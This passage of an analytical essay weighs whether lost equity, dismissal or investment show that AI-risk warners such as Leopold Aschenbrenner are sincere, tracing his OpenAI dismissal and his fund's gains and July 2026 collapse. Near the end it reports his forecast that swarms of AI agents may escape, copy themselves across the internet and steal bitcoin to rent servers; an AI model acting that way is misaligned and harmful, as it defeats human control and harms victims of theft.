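She may also need a lawyer. Under SB 53, the company pays her legal fees only if she wins, so she or her lawyer must cover them until then. She has to show that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This standard favours employees, but Korbak and Balesni would first have to show that they had reported a catastrophic danger to someone covered by the law. Conversations with METR wouldn't count, though warnings to their own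 managers might.

The cause of a dismissal is often hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch. It said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that almost nobody could prove retaliation in a case like hers, and that other employees will notice.

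The effect on future work is harder to estimate. An accusation of mishandling secrets hurts a researcher's chances at another lab about as much as any accusation can. Nonprofits are likely to be more sympathetic, and one of them, METR, has hired Greenblatt since the investigation began, but nonprofits can rarely match a lab's pay.

### Whether a dismissal can show sincerity

Kokotajlo chose to risk his equity, but people don't choose to be dismissed, so losing a job isn't a costly signal in itself. People dismissed for leaking lose as much as people dismissed for raising concerns, and both have reason to say afterwards that they were dismissed for raising concerns. This difficulty applies to Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024.

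But an employee can choose to do something that makes dismissal more likely, and the more likely she thought dismissal was, the stronger the evidence that she was sincere. Suppose the researcher with $825,000 of unvested equity saw a 5 per cent chance that criticising her lab would get her dismissed. Leaving her salary aside, her expected loss was about $41,000. Someone insincere with the same equity, who hoped to gain $300,000 in attention and job offers, would accept that risk. He would be deterred only if the chance of dismissal were above 36 per cent.

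The three researchers' statements from when they still had jobs are therefore better evidence than their later ones. Balesni had posted that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. His being happy about that suggests he didn't expect to be punished, which makes his criticism a weaker signal of sincerity. Anyone at OpenAI who writes the same thing now is probably taking a bigger risk.

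David Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports for 12 major model releases, resigned from OpenAI in the same week and explained why in an Atlantic essay on 3 October. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that he had spent three and a half years there but doesn't mention his equity. On an ordinary schedule, seven-eighths of his first grant would have vested, so resigning may have cost him a much smaller share of his equity than dismissal cost Korbak and Balesni, unless he had large later grants. He also disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm, which shows that he wanted a large audience but is little evidence of whether he believed what he said.

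Robinson's job is a better reason to listen to him than anything he gave up. He objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing systems, finding the problems and then strengthening the safeguards, and few people were better placed to see how that worked. OpenAI answered that it holds models back when it needs to slow down, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. Days earlier, it had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in internal tests. Robinson wanted AI labs to work more like nuclear power plants, with slower planning and several layers of protection. The cancellation is evidence that OpenAI doesn't release everything it builds, but it doesn't show that the company works as he wanted.

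## Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal, essay and investment fund

Aschenbrenner turned down money from OpenAI before he became the usual example of someone who warned about AI and got rich from his forecast. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, shortly before his equity would have begun to vest. By his own account, the company still offered him equity worth close to a million dollars if he signed the exit papers, and he refused. "Freedom is priceless," he told Dwarkesh Patel that June in the podcast episode *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. He was 22 and, according to Patel, had not built up any savings.

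Kokotajlo risked units he had already earned, whereas Aschenbrenner hadn't reached his vesting cliff, so OpenAI owed him no equity and was offering it in exchange for his signature. Aschenbrenner made a similar distinction, telling Patel that it was "pretty rough" to make vested equity depend on signing but that a severance agreement might be another matter. The difference matters less as evidence of sincerity, because signing would have left either man much richer.

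How much each of them could gain from being free to speak matters more. Kokotajlo had no particular plans. Within two months of his dismissal, Aschenbrenner had published a long essay on AGI and announced an investment firm based on it. If he was already planning the firm when he refused to sign, signing might have lost him a business worth far more than $1 million, and even an insincere person would have turned the equity down. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that some former colleagues suspected he had laid the groundwork while still at OpenAI, but they were guessing from how quickly the essay and the firm appeared. His refusal is still evidence that he valued his freedom to speak, but it is weaker evidence of sincerity than Kokotajlo's.

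### The memo and the leak

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on superalignment, its project to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. That year he wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign spies from stealing its models and research secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and leaders, most of whom, he says, found it helpful. After a major security incident some weeks later, he also sent it to a couple of board members. He told Patel that the board then pressed the company's leaders about security, and that the leaders were very unhappy with him. He said the human resources department gave him an official warning, and someone there told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage.

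OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing Aschenbrenner was a leak. He says this referred to a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures needed on the way to AGI, which he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. He says that people at OpenAI did this all the time and that he removed a reference to a future computing cluster before sharing the document. When he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought the line was harmless because the company had already announced a four-year plan for superalignment.

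By his account, OpenAI also complained that he hadn't been forthcoming about who had received the document and that he had discussed AI policy with outsiders. He said a lawyer also asked about his team's loyalty and about his behaviour in November 2023, when the board briefly removed Altman. Aschenbrenner was one of the few employees who hadn't signed a letter calling for the board to resign.

He says OpenAI told him that it was dismissing him, rather than just warning him, because of his earlier warning over the memo. OpenAI disputes this. Goldman reports that a spokesperson said the security concerns he raised "did not lead to his separation", and that the company disagreed with many of his claims about its security and his departure. Both sides agree that he shared a document, but they disagree about whether it contained anything confidential and whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone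 else for sharing it. Outsiders could judge this much better if they could read the document and the warning.

The fullest account of the dismissal comes from a sympathetic interview by Patel, who introduced Aschenbrenner as a friend. Two people told Goldman they had overheard Aschenbrenner tell Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, how many AI chips OpenAI had. Aschenbrenner and Wang deny it, and it wasn't part of OpenAI's case for firing him. If the story is true, he was careless with at least one secret, but that wouldn't make the document he shared confidential.

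### What *Situational Awareness* warned of

Aschenbrenner published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024 and spent more than four hours discussing it with Patel. He argued that people could see AGI coming by about 2027 if they extended a few existing trends. One was the computing power that companies use to train their largest models, which had been growing about tenfold every two years. He told Patel what this would mean for the biggest training cluster, a huge group of connected chips:

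| Year | Power the cluster needs | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10 megawatts | $500 million |
| 2024 | 100 megawatts | Billions of dollars |
| 2026 | 1 gigawatt | Tens of billions |
| 2028 | 10 gigawatts | Hundreds of billions |
| 2030 | 100 gigawatts | $1 trillion |

One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and 100 gigawatts would take more than a fifth of American electricity production. Aschenbrenner thought total investment in AI, including the chips that run finished models, was on course to reach $1 trillion by 2027.

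The essay also relied on what he called "unhobbling", or removing limits that stop a model from using its intelligence. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model for most of his time there, could reason for the equivalent of about three minutes of human thought before it got stuck. He argued that if researchers could extend that to a few months, a chatbot would become more like a remote colleague. He expected models to be smarter than most college graduates by 2025 or 2026 and as smart as the best experts by 2027 or 2028. Companies could then use them for AI research, which he thought would soon lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

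Aschenbrenner warned mainly about who would control superintelligence. He thought it would be decisive for national power, that China would try to steal it, and that the American labs were doing little to prevent this. He wanted much stronger security at the labs, opposed building essential computing clusters in Middle Eastern dictatorships, and expected AGI to become a government project. He also worried about losing control of superhuman AI and wanted an all-out research effort on the problem, but he thought it was solvable.

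Kokotajlo and Coxon objected to the race to build AGI, whereas Aschenbrenner mostly feared that America would lose it. Goldman reports that many AI safety researchers felt betrayed because he had come from their circles and seemed to have turned their arguments for caution into a pitch to investors. A former OpenAI governance researcher told her that some people who worry about extinction "basically think he sold out". Others agreed with most of his predictions and were glad that powerful people were reading them.

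The essay's ideas weren't especially new. One AI governance expert told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had taken "what was already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" and packaged it well. The essay is therefore fairly good evidence of what lab researchers believed in 2024, but Aschenbrenner's agreement with them added little independent support for those beliefs. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes the New Yorker writer Stephen Witt, who thinks several of the essay's main predictions have already come true.

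### The fund's backers and returns

Aschenbrenner gave Patel two reasons for starting an investment firm. The first was that capital would matter a great deal after AGI arrived, and an investor who bought before the market understood this could perhaps multiply his money a hundredfold. The second was independence, since almost everyone else who saw AGI coming worked somewhere that limited what they could say. He knew that investors can be right about a technology and still lose everything through bad timing, and he said that "not blowing up is task number one and two."

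Aschenbrenner's fund shares the essay's name. Its first backers were Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Carl Shulman, an AI forecaster who had once worked at a hedge fund, became director of research. Aschenbrenner had no professional investing experience, according to The Business Times' *Rise and fall of Situational Awareness*. A spokesperson told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had put almost all his own wealth into the fund.

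Accounts of the fund's starting capital differ. Freedom Bunker's *After Losing 65%, Leopold Aschenbrenner Pens 167-Page Letter Predicting Worthless Nvidia* (2026), which is scornful but draws on his letter to investors, reports that the fund launched in November 2024 with a little over $100 million. The German article *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* gives about $225 million, and Newcomer's *The Abrupt Fall of Situational Awareness* gives "a few hundred million". New funds often raise money in stages, so the larger figures may include investors who joined after the launch. The letter is the most direct source for the launch.

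The fund bought shares in companies that would supply the AI build-out, such as makers of memory chips, power companies and data-centre operators. It also sold short the shares of software companies that Aschenbrenner expected AI to ruin, which means it borrowed shares and sold them, hoping to buy them back for less. His best-known success was the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix. He bought its shares at around 180,000 won each, and they later reached 2.9 million, sixteen times as much. The fund also bought a stake in Anthropic early in 2025, when investors valued the company at $60 billion.

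Goldman reported that the fund gained 47 per cent after fees in the first half of 2025, while the American stock market rose about 6 per cent, according to Residual Research's *Inside Situational Awareness LP’s Q4 2025 13F*. The Financial Times saw a letter reporting a gain of 439 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to AI World's *The big AI short that broke Situational Awareness* (2026). The Business Times gives a gain of 270 per cent for the five months to May. If both figures are right, the fund gained about 46 per cent in June alone.

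| Period | Reported return after fees | Value of $100 invested at the start of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 193% | $293 |
| January to June 2026 | 439% | About $1,580 |
| July to September 2026 | −65% | About $550 |

Bloomberg's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Wild Third Quarter, Report Says* reports that the fund lost 65 per cent in the quarter but was still up 88.5 per cent for the year. That gain applies only to people who had invested by 1 January. Someone who joined at the end of May had lost about half their money by September, and someone who joined on 1 July had $35 left of every $100.

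### How large the fund was

Press reports of the fund's peak size range from "well over $20 billion" to $45 billion, partly because they measure different things. The fund's mandatory filings with the SEC, the financial regulator, are the most reliable source, but none gives the fund's total value after debts.

Large investors file a Form 13F every quarter, listing their American-listed shares and certain options. The form omits short sales, foreign shares such as SK Hynix, stakes in private companies and any borrowing. It also counts an option at the value of the shares it covers, which can be many times what the option cost. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) shows that more than 60 per cent of the filing's total was put options, mostly on AI chip companies. Put options gain value when shares fall, so the total is misleading as a measure of money invested in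 AI.

Investment firms also file a Form ADV. *Situational Awareness LP* (kiankyars, 2026) reproduces the main figures from this fund's form. These are gross assets, so they include whatever the fund bought with borrowed money.

| Figure | Date | Kind of source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.52 billion | End of 2025 | 13F filing, from Residual Research | American-listed shares and options |
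| Just over $4 billion | Start of 2026 | Investor letter, from Freedom Bunker | Assets minus debts |
| $9.28 billion | Filing available in April 2026 | Form ADV, from kiankyars | All assets, without subtracting debts |
| $13.68 billion | End of March 2026 | 13F filing | American-listed shares and options, including $8.46 billion of puts |
| Well over $20 billion | About June 2026 | Press, from Newcomer | Apparently assets minus debts |
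| About $40 billion | End of June 2026 | Press, based on the investor letter | Assets minus debts |
| $45 billion | Early July 2026 | Press | Assets, including loans and private stakes, according to the German article |

The lower press figure may be older, since a fund worth $20 billion at the start of June would have been worth over $29 billion by the end of it after a gain of 46 per cent. The $45 billion figure is harder to interpret, because some reports call it capital and others call it assets. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, says the fund had $45 billion in capital and was left with $10 billion. But Aschenbrenner reported a loss of 67 per cent for July, which would have left $15 billion. If $10 billion was left, the fund began the month with about $30 billion of its own and its investors' money and lost about $20 billion. If it began with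 $40 billion, it lost about $27 billion. Varun's figure of $35 billion for the loss is probably too high, since it matches the difference between $45 billion and $10 billion.

### How borrowing forces a fund to sell

Leverage made both the gains and the losses larger. A bank that lends to a fund wants the fund to keep enough of its own capital to absorb losses. If prices fall too far, the bank makes a margin call, which is a demand for more cash or other security, and a fund with no spare cash has to sell investments.

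Suppose a fund has capital of 100, borrows 250 from a bank and buys shares worth 350. If the shares fall by 20 per cent, the fund loses 70. It still owes the bank 250, so the whole loss comes out of its own capital.

| | Shares | Debt | Capital | Shares per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 350 | 250 | 100 | 3.5 |
| After a 20% fall | 280 | 250 | 30 | 9.3 |
| After selling 175 at the market price | 105 | 75 | 30 | 3.5 |
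| After selling 175 at a 10% discount | 105 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 8.4 |

To get back to its original ratio, the fund has to sell 175, five-eighths of the shares it has left. Sales that large usually push prices down. If the fund can sell only at a 10 per cent discount, it loses more than half its remaining capital and is almost as overstretched as it was before the sale. Rival traders who expect these sales can bet against the same shares and make the fall worse.

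A fund with no debt would have had 80 left and could have waited. If the shares had then risen by 25 per cent, back to their original price, it would have recovered to 100. The leveraged fund that sold 175 at the market price would have recovered to only about 56, because it had sold most of its shares before they rose. Aschenbrenner could therefore have gone bankrupt in 2026 even if he was right about AI share prices in 2028.

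Sources disagree on how much leverage his fund had. Roytburg, citing the Wall Street Journal, says it borrowed $3 to $4 for every $1 of capital. The German article says it held about $4 of shares for every $1 of capital, which would mean it borrowed about $3. According to Freedom Bunker, Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund entered July with $1.60 of shares and $1 of short positions for every $1 of capital.

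The disagreement may be partly about timing and whether to count the short positions. With capital of 100, the fund would have owned shares worth 160 and sold short shares worth 100. If the shares it owned fell by 15 per cent and those it had sold short rose by 7 per cent, it would have lost 31, which is the percentage Aschenbrenner says it had lost by 22 July. Its positions would then have totalled 243 against capital of 69, a ratio of 3.5. So the fund could have begun the month well below the press's range and been inside it three weeks later without adding any positions. But this doesn't explain a claim that it borrowed four dollars for every dollar of capital, and only the banks' records could settle the matter.

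### The crash of July 2026

AI shares fell sharply in July as investors worried that the enormous spending on data centres might not pay off. The fund's short positions should have protected it, and some did make money. The fund had shorted the American memory maker Micron, whose shares fell by about 30 per cent. But its holdings in SK Hynix and the Japanese memory maker Kioxia fell by 55 to 65 per cent. The software and outsourcing companies it had bet against rose by 30 to 50 per cent, so it lost money on those short positions too.

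Even then, Aschenbrenner was encouraging people to invest more, calling it "a particularly good time to add funds" in a letter of 24 July, according to Freedom Bunker's *How Merciless The Market Is* (2026). Less than a week later, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan were demanding collateral that he couldn't produce. Other traders had worked out what he owned and were betting that he would have to sell it. He later compared the episode to a bank run.

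He tried to raise money by selling private stakes, including $3.5 billion of the fund's Anthropic shares, but the deal failed. Before markets opened on 30 July, Ken Griffin's investment firm Citadel bought most of the public portfolio at more than 10 per cent below the market price, Roytburg reports. Mint's *From Nvidia to gold, why this 25-year-old investor sees a $500 trillion wealth wipeout coming* puts the sale at roughly $16 billion. Some reports say that he sold all the fund's public shares, but according to Freedom Bunker's account of his letter, the fund closed every short position and sold only half of the shares it owned. Many of the shares he sold rose by 20 per cent or more that day, according to the German article.

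Aschenbrenner took responsibility. "We came closer to permanent capital impairment than is acceptable to us," he wrote to investors on the day of the sale, in a letter seen by the Reuters reporters Sen and Saini. In November he argued that the fund should have lost about half its value in July, but that its survival should never have been in doubt. He blamed the way he had built the fund and stood by his forecast about AI. The distinction is reasonable in principle, because borrowing can ruin an investor whose forecast is correct. But in July he was also badly wrong about how particular shares would move relative to one another. Software shares did not fall as he had predicted, and borrowing less would not have changed that.

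### The October sell-off and the Anthropic stake

A week after the sale to Citadel, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* that the fund had made a new bet of $400 million. Its 13F filing for the end of September listed nine positions worth about $1.58 billion, according to Business Standard. The largest was a $441 million stake in SharonAI, a small Australian company that rents out computing power. About two-thirds of the total was in call options, or rights to buy shares.

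Aschenbrenner has told investors that the fund no longer borrows, but call options also multiply gains and losses. Mint reports that the fund spent about $315 million on them in September, and the filing values the shares they cover at just over $1 billion. If those shares don't rise far enough, the fund can lose everything it paid for the options. The options fit the rule he announced in November, "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never," because the fund can't lose more than it paid for them and no bank can force it to sell other holdings to cover the loss.

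AI shares fell again in October, after the period covered by his third-quarter results. SharonAI lost 58 per cent that month, the data-centre company IREN 41 per cent and its competitor Nebius 35 per cent. If the fund kept its whole stake in SharonAI, it lost about $256 million on those shares in October. NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* notes that every holding in the filing had fallen by mid-November. But a 13F lists only the holdings at the end of a quarter, so it doesn't show whether he had sold any of them before they fell. SharonAI's shares then rose by more than 50 per cent after his November letter circulated, according to Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important*.

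The Anthropic stake did much better. By the company's listing in November, it was worth 14.8 times what the fund had paid, Freedom Bunker reports. Aschenbrenner told investors that about 70 per cent of the portfolio was now in public companies and 30 per cent in private ones. Much of that 70 per cent is presumably the newly listed Anthropic stock, so the figure doesn't mean he had rebuilt his old portfolio. He said he might reduce the stake, although he was "highly bullish" at the listing price.

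Aschenbrenner married Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, within days of the sale to Citadel. In the November letter he disclosed the marriage and said that the couple never discuss confidential company information and that he now needs clearance before trading Anthropic shares. He added that the SEC had been asking questions about July. Such questions are unsurprising after a collapse on that scale and aren't evidence of wrongdoing.

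In that letter, which ran to more than 160 pages, Aschenbrenner predicted superintelligence in 2028. A stock analyst made it public by posting it online, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026). Aschenbrenner wrote that he was hiring an experienced chief risk officer and that the fund wasn't taking new money for now. He expected to sell short again one day, and possibly to borrow again, though less than before.

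He has also discussed a relaunch with banks and investors. Sen calls it "Situational Awareness 2.0" in *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Q3*, and Hedgeweek reports in *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* that the plans include trading with borrowed money again. At the end of November, he hadn't decided how much the relaunched fund would borrow, how it would raise money or what form it would take, and the original fund was still operating.

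## Whether profiting from a forecast weakens a warning

In his November 2026 letter, Aschenbrenner told investors that within a year either his fund or the market would have "an extraordinary amount of egg on the face", Mint reports. He stands to make a great deal of money if other people accept his forecast, which is a reason to distrust it, although his willingness to risk large losses if he is wrong suggests that he believes it.

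### The conflict argument and the bet argument

The conflict argument treats a warner's investments as a reason to discount what he says:

- He owns something that rises in price when people believe his forecast.
- What he says affects what they believe.
- He can sell, or collect fees, before anyone learns whether he was right.
- He therefore has a reason to exaggerate.

The bet argument treats the same investments as a reason to take him seriously:

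- He has put money on his forecast.
- He will lose it if the forecast is wrong.
- Someone who didn't believe the forecast would expect to lose, and so wouldn't invest.
- He therefore believes it, and he has had good reason to check it.

The arguments conflict mainly over timing. Share prices move when investors change their minds, which can happen years before anyone knows who was right. A warner who has to hold his shares until the outcome is known is betting that his forecast is true, but if he can sell as soon as investors are convinced, he is betting only that he can persuade them.

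Aschenbrenner does seem able to influence investors. According to The Free Press' *How to Lose $35 Billion*, they studied his fund's filings to buy whatever he was buying. When a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek set off a fall in AI shares in January 2025, a major technology fund reportedly held back from selling after an analyst said "Leopold says it's fine" (Goldman, 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*).

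The bet argument draws heavily on economists who wanted public commentators to risk money on their claims. Alex Tabarrok made the case in *A bet is a tax on bullshit* (2012), while discussing the election forecaster Nate Silver. He later explained in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* that betting costs careless talkers money and also makes people think more carefully and speak more precisely. Another economist, Robin Hanson, persuaded Bryan Caplan, who wrote in Econlib's *The most profound way I changed my mind* (2016) that intellectuals who won't bet on their beliefs are "tricksters, frauds, phonies, eels, and blowhards". A reader objected that someone can be confident and still dislike risk.

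In Econlib (2013), Caplan summed up Hanson and Tabarrok's position as the view that bets are a very good way to discover what people really think and who is right. The second claim is much stronger, because a bet is evidence of sincerity as soon as someone makes it but not of accuracy until somebody wins.

Tabarrok also saw the conflict of interest. He suggested that a trust should hold part of Silver's salary, choose at random which side of the election to bet on, and tell him only afterwards. Silver would then have had no reason to talk up either candidate. But if the bet were made at Silver's own odds, a random choice would leave him as likely to gain from a mistake as to lose from it. Letting an opponent choose would solve this, since the opponent would bet on whichever side Silver had underestimated. An investor in AI shares has neither safeguard, because he chooses his own side and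 can keep talking while he holds the shares.

### What a chip and power fund bets on

Tabarrok thought that an investment portfolio reveals only "a few coarse beliefs", because there are far more possible futures than assets to buy. Caplan similarly wrote in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, on Bet On It, that portfolios are real bets on only a narrow range of questions. Their colleague Tyler Cowen disagreed. He thought small personal bets were mostly for show, and that people reveal more through how they spend their money and time.

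A fund that owns chip makers and power companies does reveal a coarse belief about AI:

| Future | What happens to the fund | What the gains are worth to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances safely | It gains | He can spend them, give them away or reinvest them |
| AI advances and ends in catastrophe | It may gain for some years first | Nothing, once the catastrophe happens |
| AI stalls | It loses | There are none |

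Suppose three people can each buy $100 of AI shares. The shares double if AI advances safely and become worthless if it stalls. In a catastrophe, money no longer matters, so each person counts the result as zero.

| | Advances safely | Catastrophe | Stalls | Expected gain on $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unworried | 60% | 0% | 40% | $20 |
| Worried | 45% | 25% | 30% | $15 |
| Very alarmed | 15% | 75% | 10% | $5 |

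All three expect to gain, so all three might buy. The shares attract them because each thinks safe progress is one and a half times as likely as a stall. Their purchases don't reveal that one of them thinks catastrophe impossible and another expects it. Aschenbrenner's fund is therefore good evidence that he believes in fast progress, but it reveals almost nothing about how likely he thinks catastrophe is. It reveals a little because a very alarmed person has less reason to save and might prefer to spend the $100 now.

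People can bet on a catastrophe. For example, an optimist could pay a pessimist $100 today in exchange for a promise of $200 in five years if humanity is still around. Ignoring interest, the pessimist should accept only if he thinks the chance of survival is below half. Buying shares in a memory-chip company is not this kind of bet.

People who survived a catastrophe would still need money. According to Freedom Bunker, Aschenbrenner wrote in his letter that there is a 10 per cent chance that governments will shut AI down completely after some disaster, and that shares could then fall by 80 per cent. A fund full of AI shares would lose heavily, so his investments suggest that he considers this outcome unlikely.

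The purchase also implies a belief about the market. Caplan points out in Econlib that a share price may already reflect what an investor expects. Someone who is sure that AI will advance quickly has no reason to buy if everyone else is sure too. Aschenbrenner must therefore think that other investors underestimate AI, and his lab experience gives him less of an advantage in judging that than in forecasting AI itself. For the same reason, a warner who expects AGI soon and owns no AI shares isn't necessarily insincere, because he may think their price is already high enough.

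Some investments don't reveal what the investor expects. The economist Noah Smith, quoted in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, argued that to protect themselves against an event, people can bet on it even if they think it unlikely. A translator might buy AI shares because AI could destroy her income, much as she insures her house without expecting a fire. Aschenbrenner isn't hedging in this way, because his savings, income and reputation all benefit if AI advances quickly. Hindustan Times calls him "doubly long" on Anthropic because of his fund's stake and his wife's job there. His investments therefore reveal more about his forecast than the translator's do about hers, though he also has more to gain from persuading others.

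### Which of his claims the conflict affects

Aschenbrenner benefits when investors believe that AI companies will be enormously profitable, but not if they conclude that governments must stop the companies. He argues in his letter that serious regulation would "likely be good for the AI trade", since even a slowed industry would grow faster than the market expects. But he also projects that Anthropic's annualised revenue will reach about $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027 without heavy restrictions and $420 billion with them. He therefore has a financial reason to play down any danger that would lead to heavy restrictions.

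The conflict-of-interest argument is therefore strong against his revenue forecast but weak against his warnings of harm. According to the letter, there is a reasonable chance that swarms of AI agents will escape next year, copy themselves across the internet and steal bitcoin to rent more servers. Few fund managers would invent that risk to reassure investors in AI. They might invent it if alarm raises share prices, as people who call such warnings advertising believe. He could also sincerely believe what he says about the agents and be wrong.

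### Fees and other people's money

The bet argument assumes that the warner's own money is at risk, but a fund manager mostly bets with other people's money. Suppose a manager has $5 million of his own in a $1 billion fund and keeps 20 per cent of the profits on everyone else's money, a traditional rate for hedge funds. He is considering an investment that will either double or halve the fund. If the fund doubles, he makes $5 million on his own money and $199 million in fees, and if it halves, he loses $2.5 million.

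Someone investing only his own $5 million would need to think the chance of doubling was at least one in three. The manager would profit on average even if the chance were just over 1 per cent. His decision to invest is therefore almost no evidence that he believes in the investment, although he would also risk damage to his reputation.

Aschenbrenner's position was better than that, because he had almost all his wealth in the fund. But he had started with almost no savings, so at first nearly all the money at risk belonged to other people. By July 2026 he had much more to lose. If he had kept all his savings in the fund since January, he lost about two-thirds of them in July, although he was still well ahead for the year.

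His July invitation to clients to add money deserves more suspicion than anything in his essay. The fund was already losing heavily, so new money would have helped him whether or not it was a good time to invest. He may well have believed it was, since he kept his own savings in the fund, but his invitation was still a poor basis for anyone else's decision to invest.

### Short sellers who publish their research

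Someone who invests before he gives a warning can profit from the reaction to it. Investing afterwards is better evidence of what he believes, because the price he pays already includes that reaction.

*Situational Awareness* came out months before the fund launched, so it couldn't have been a way to raise the price of shares the fund already held. The conflict of interest in 2024 was that the essay could attract clients. It did help the fund raise money, and Goldman describes it as a book-length investment thesis that appealed to a certain kind of investor.

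In November 2026 he was praising investments he already owned. If the fund had kept its whole stake in SharonAI, the jump in the share price after his letter circulated would have been worth about $90 million, less than 1 per cent of what the fund probably had left. He hadn't published the letter himself, so the jump isn't evidence that he was trying to move the price.

Some short sellers bet that a company's shares will fall, publish an accusation against it, and profit if people believe them, which is what a suspicious reader fears from an investor with a warning. *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* (Ljungqvist and Qian, 2016) studied 124 such campaigns in the United States between 2006 and 2011. The companies' shares lost a total of $14.8 billion in value. Investors also looked up the companies' official filings much more often, which suggests that many of them checked the accusations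 before selling. A fall in price doesn't prove an accusation true, but the short sellers' profit motive didn't stop investors from finding their research useful.

In *Short and Distort*, Mitts (2020) found a worse pattern in 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on medium-sized and large companies from 2010 to 2017. Share prices fell after the attacks and then recovered sharply, and he estimated that the attacks had mispriced shares by more than $20.1 billion. Unusual options trading preceded the posts, according to The Japan Times (2022). In an earlier version, summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Short and Distort* (2018), Mitts compared pseudonymous attacks with ones published under real names. He attributed the difference to reputation, because investors soon stop believing a named author who misleads them, while a pseudonymous author can start again under another name.

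Critics dispute his method, arguing that companies' earnings announcements caused the rebounds. *Looking Under the Hood of Activist Fraud Campaigns* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) describes a later study that also found less abuse. In a third of the campaigns, the share price fell and bounced back within five days, as it would if a short seller had lied and quickly taken his profit. But the rebounds didn't last, and in the long run those shares did no better than those in the other campaigns. The study found no systematic evidence that short sellers rushed to close their positions after publishing.

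This evidence suggests that a profit motive does the most harm when nobody can hold the speaker responsible. Aschenbrenner writes under his own name and has a reputation to lose, but his reputation can restrain him only slowly. Investors can start checking an accusation of fraud against a company's existing accounts the same day, whereas nobody can yet check whether superintelligence will arrive in 2028. Until then, he can go on raising money.

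### What his critics and defenders say

Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, made a version of the bet argument to Goldman. He called the fund a "theory of change", meaning that Aschenbrenner was earning a credible voice in finance by backing his convictions with money. Douglas is Aschenbrenner's friend and former roommate, and he works for a company in which the fund owns shares, which may bias his praise. Graham Duncan, an experienced investor who put his own money into the fund and advises it, also praised Aschenbrenner's judgement but conceded, "He could yet be proven wrong."

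The most serious criticism of Aschenbrenner is that his forecast could do harm even if he is sincere. A former strategist in effective altruism, a movement that has funded much work on AI risk, told Goldman that talk of a race to AGI "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy". If American officials believe that China is racing, they will race too, and China will respond. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI at the same time as Aschenbrenner, had admired the essay, but he worried that people who want to speed up AI regardless of the consequences would use it even if Aschenbrenner didn't agree with them.

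The strategist also objected that a fund this large is "meaningfully providing capital" to the industry. That is truer of its investment in an Anthropic funding round, which helped pay for the company's work, than of its purchases of SK Hynix shares on the stock exchange, where the money goes to the seller. Aschenbrenner could answer that someone else would have bought the same shares, which is probably true for a popular company but doubtful for a small one that struggles to raise money.

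One former OpenAI researcher told Goldman that either Aschenbrenner no longer thinks extinction is a big danger "or he is arguably being disingenuous". Aschenbrenner could also think the danger is real but solvable, as he wrote in the essay, or that his investments make little difference to it. The table of futures shows that someone who is very afraid of AI can still expect to profit from it.

People in effective altruism sometimes defend a lucrative career as a way to earn money for good causes, and profits from AI could pay for research on its dangers. The fund would be a sensible hedge for a donor because it would make the most money when AI is advancing quickly and the research is most urgent. The defence depends on how much he gives away and how soon, since money that arrives after a catastrophe can't help prevent it. His donations would also have to do more good than any harm the investments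 cause.

Hindustan Times reports that investors value Aschenbrenner's "extraordinary closeness to the action". He says his fund arranged the first meeting between Anthropic and SK Hynix, and it has owned shares in both. The fund has also shared an office with Dwarkesh Patel and with Dylan Patel, who runs an influential research firm. These contacts probably make Aschenbrenner better informed, which is a reason to listen to him, but many of them share his outlook.

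None of this is evidence of improper trading. The SEC has subpoenaed Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America, which handled the fund's trading and financing, according to Dina's *The SEC wants to know who lent Aschenbrenner the money* (2026). Nobody had accused the fund of wrongdoing, and it promised to cooperate with regulators, according to Cadena 3's *El fondo de inversión en IA que casi colapsa*.

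### What the July losses refute

The fund profits from fast AI progress only if several other things also happen. Companies have to respond by spending more on chips, memory and power, and the firms the fund owns have to keep the profits. Those firms' shares also have to be underpriced when the fund buys them, and investors have to recognize this before the fund's lenders demand their money. The July losses show that the fund couldn't wait for investors to do so, but they are much weaker evidence about whether AI is improving.

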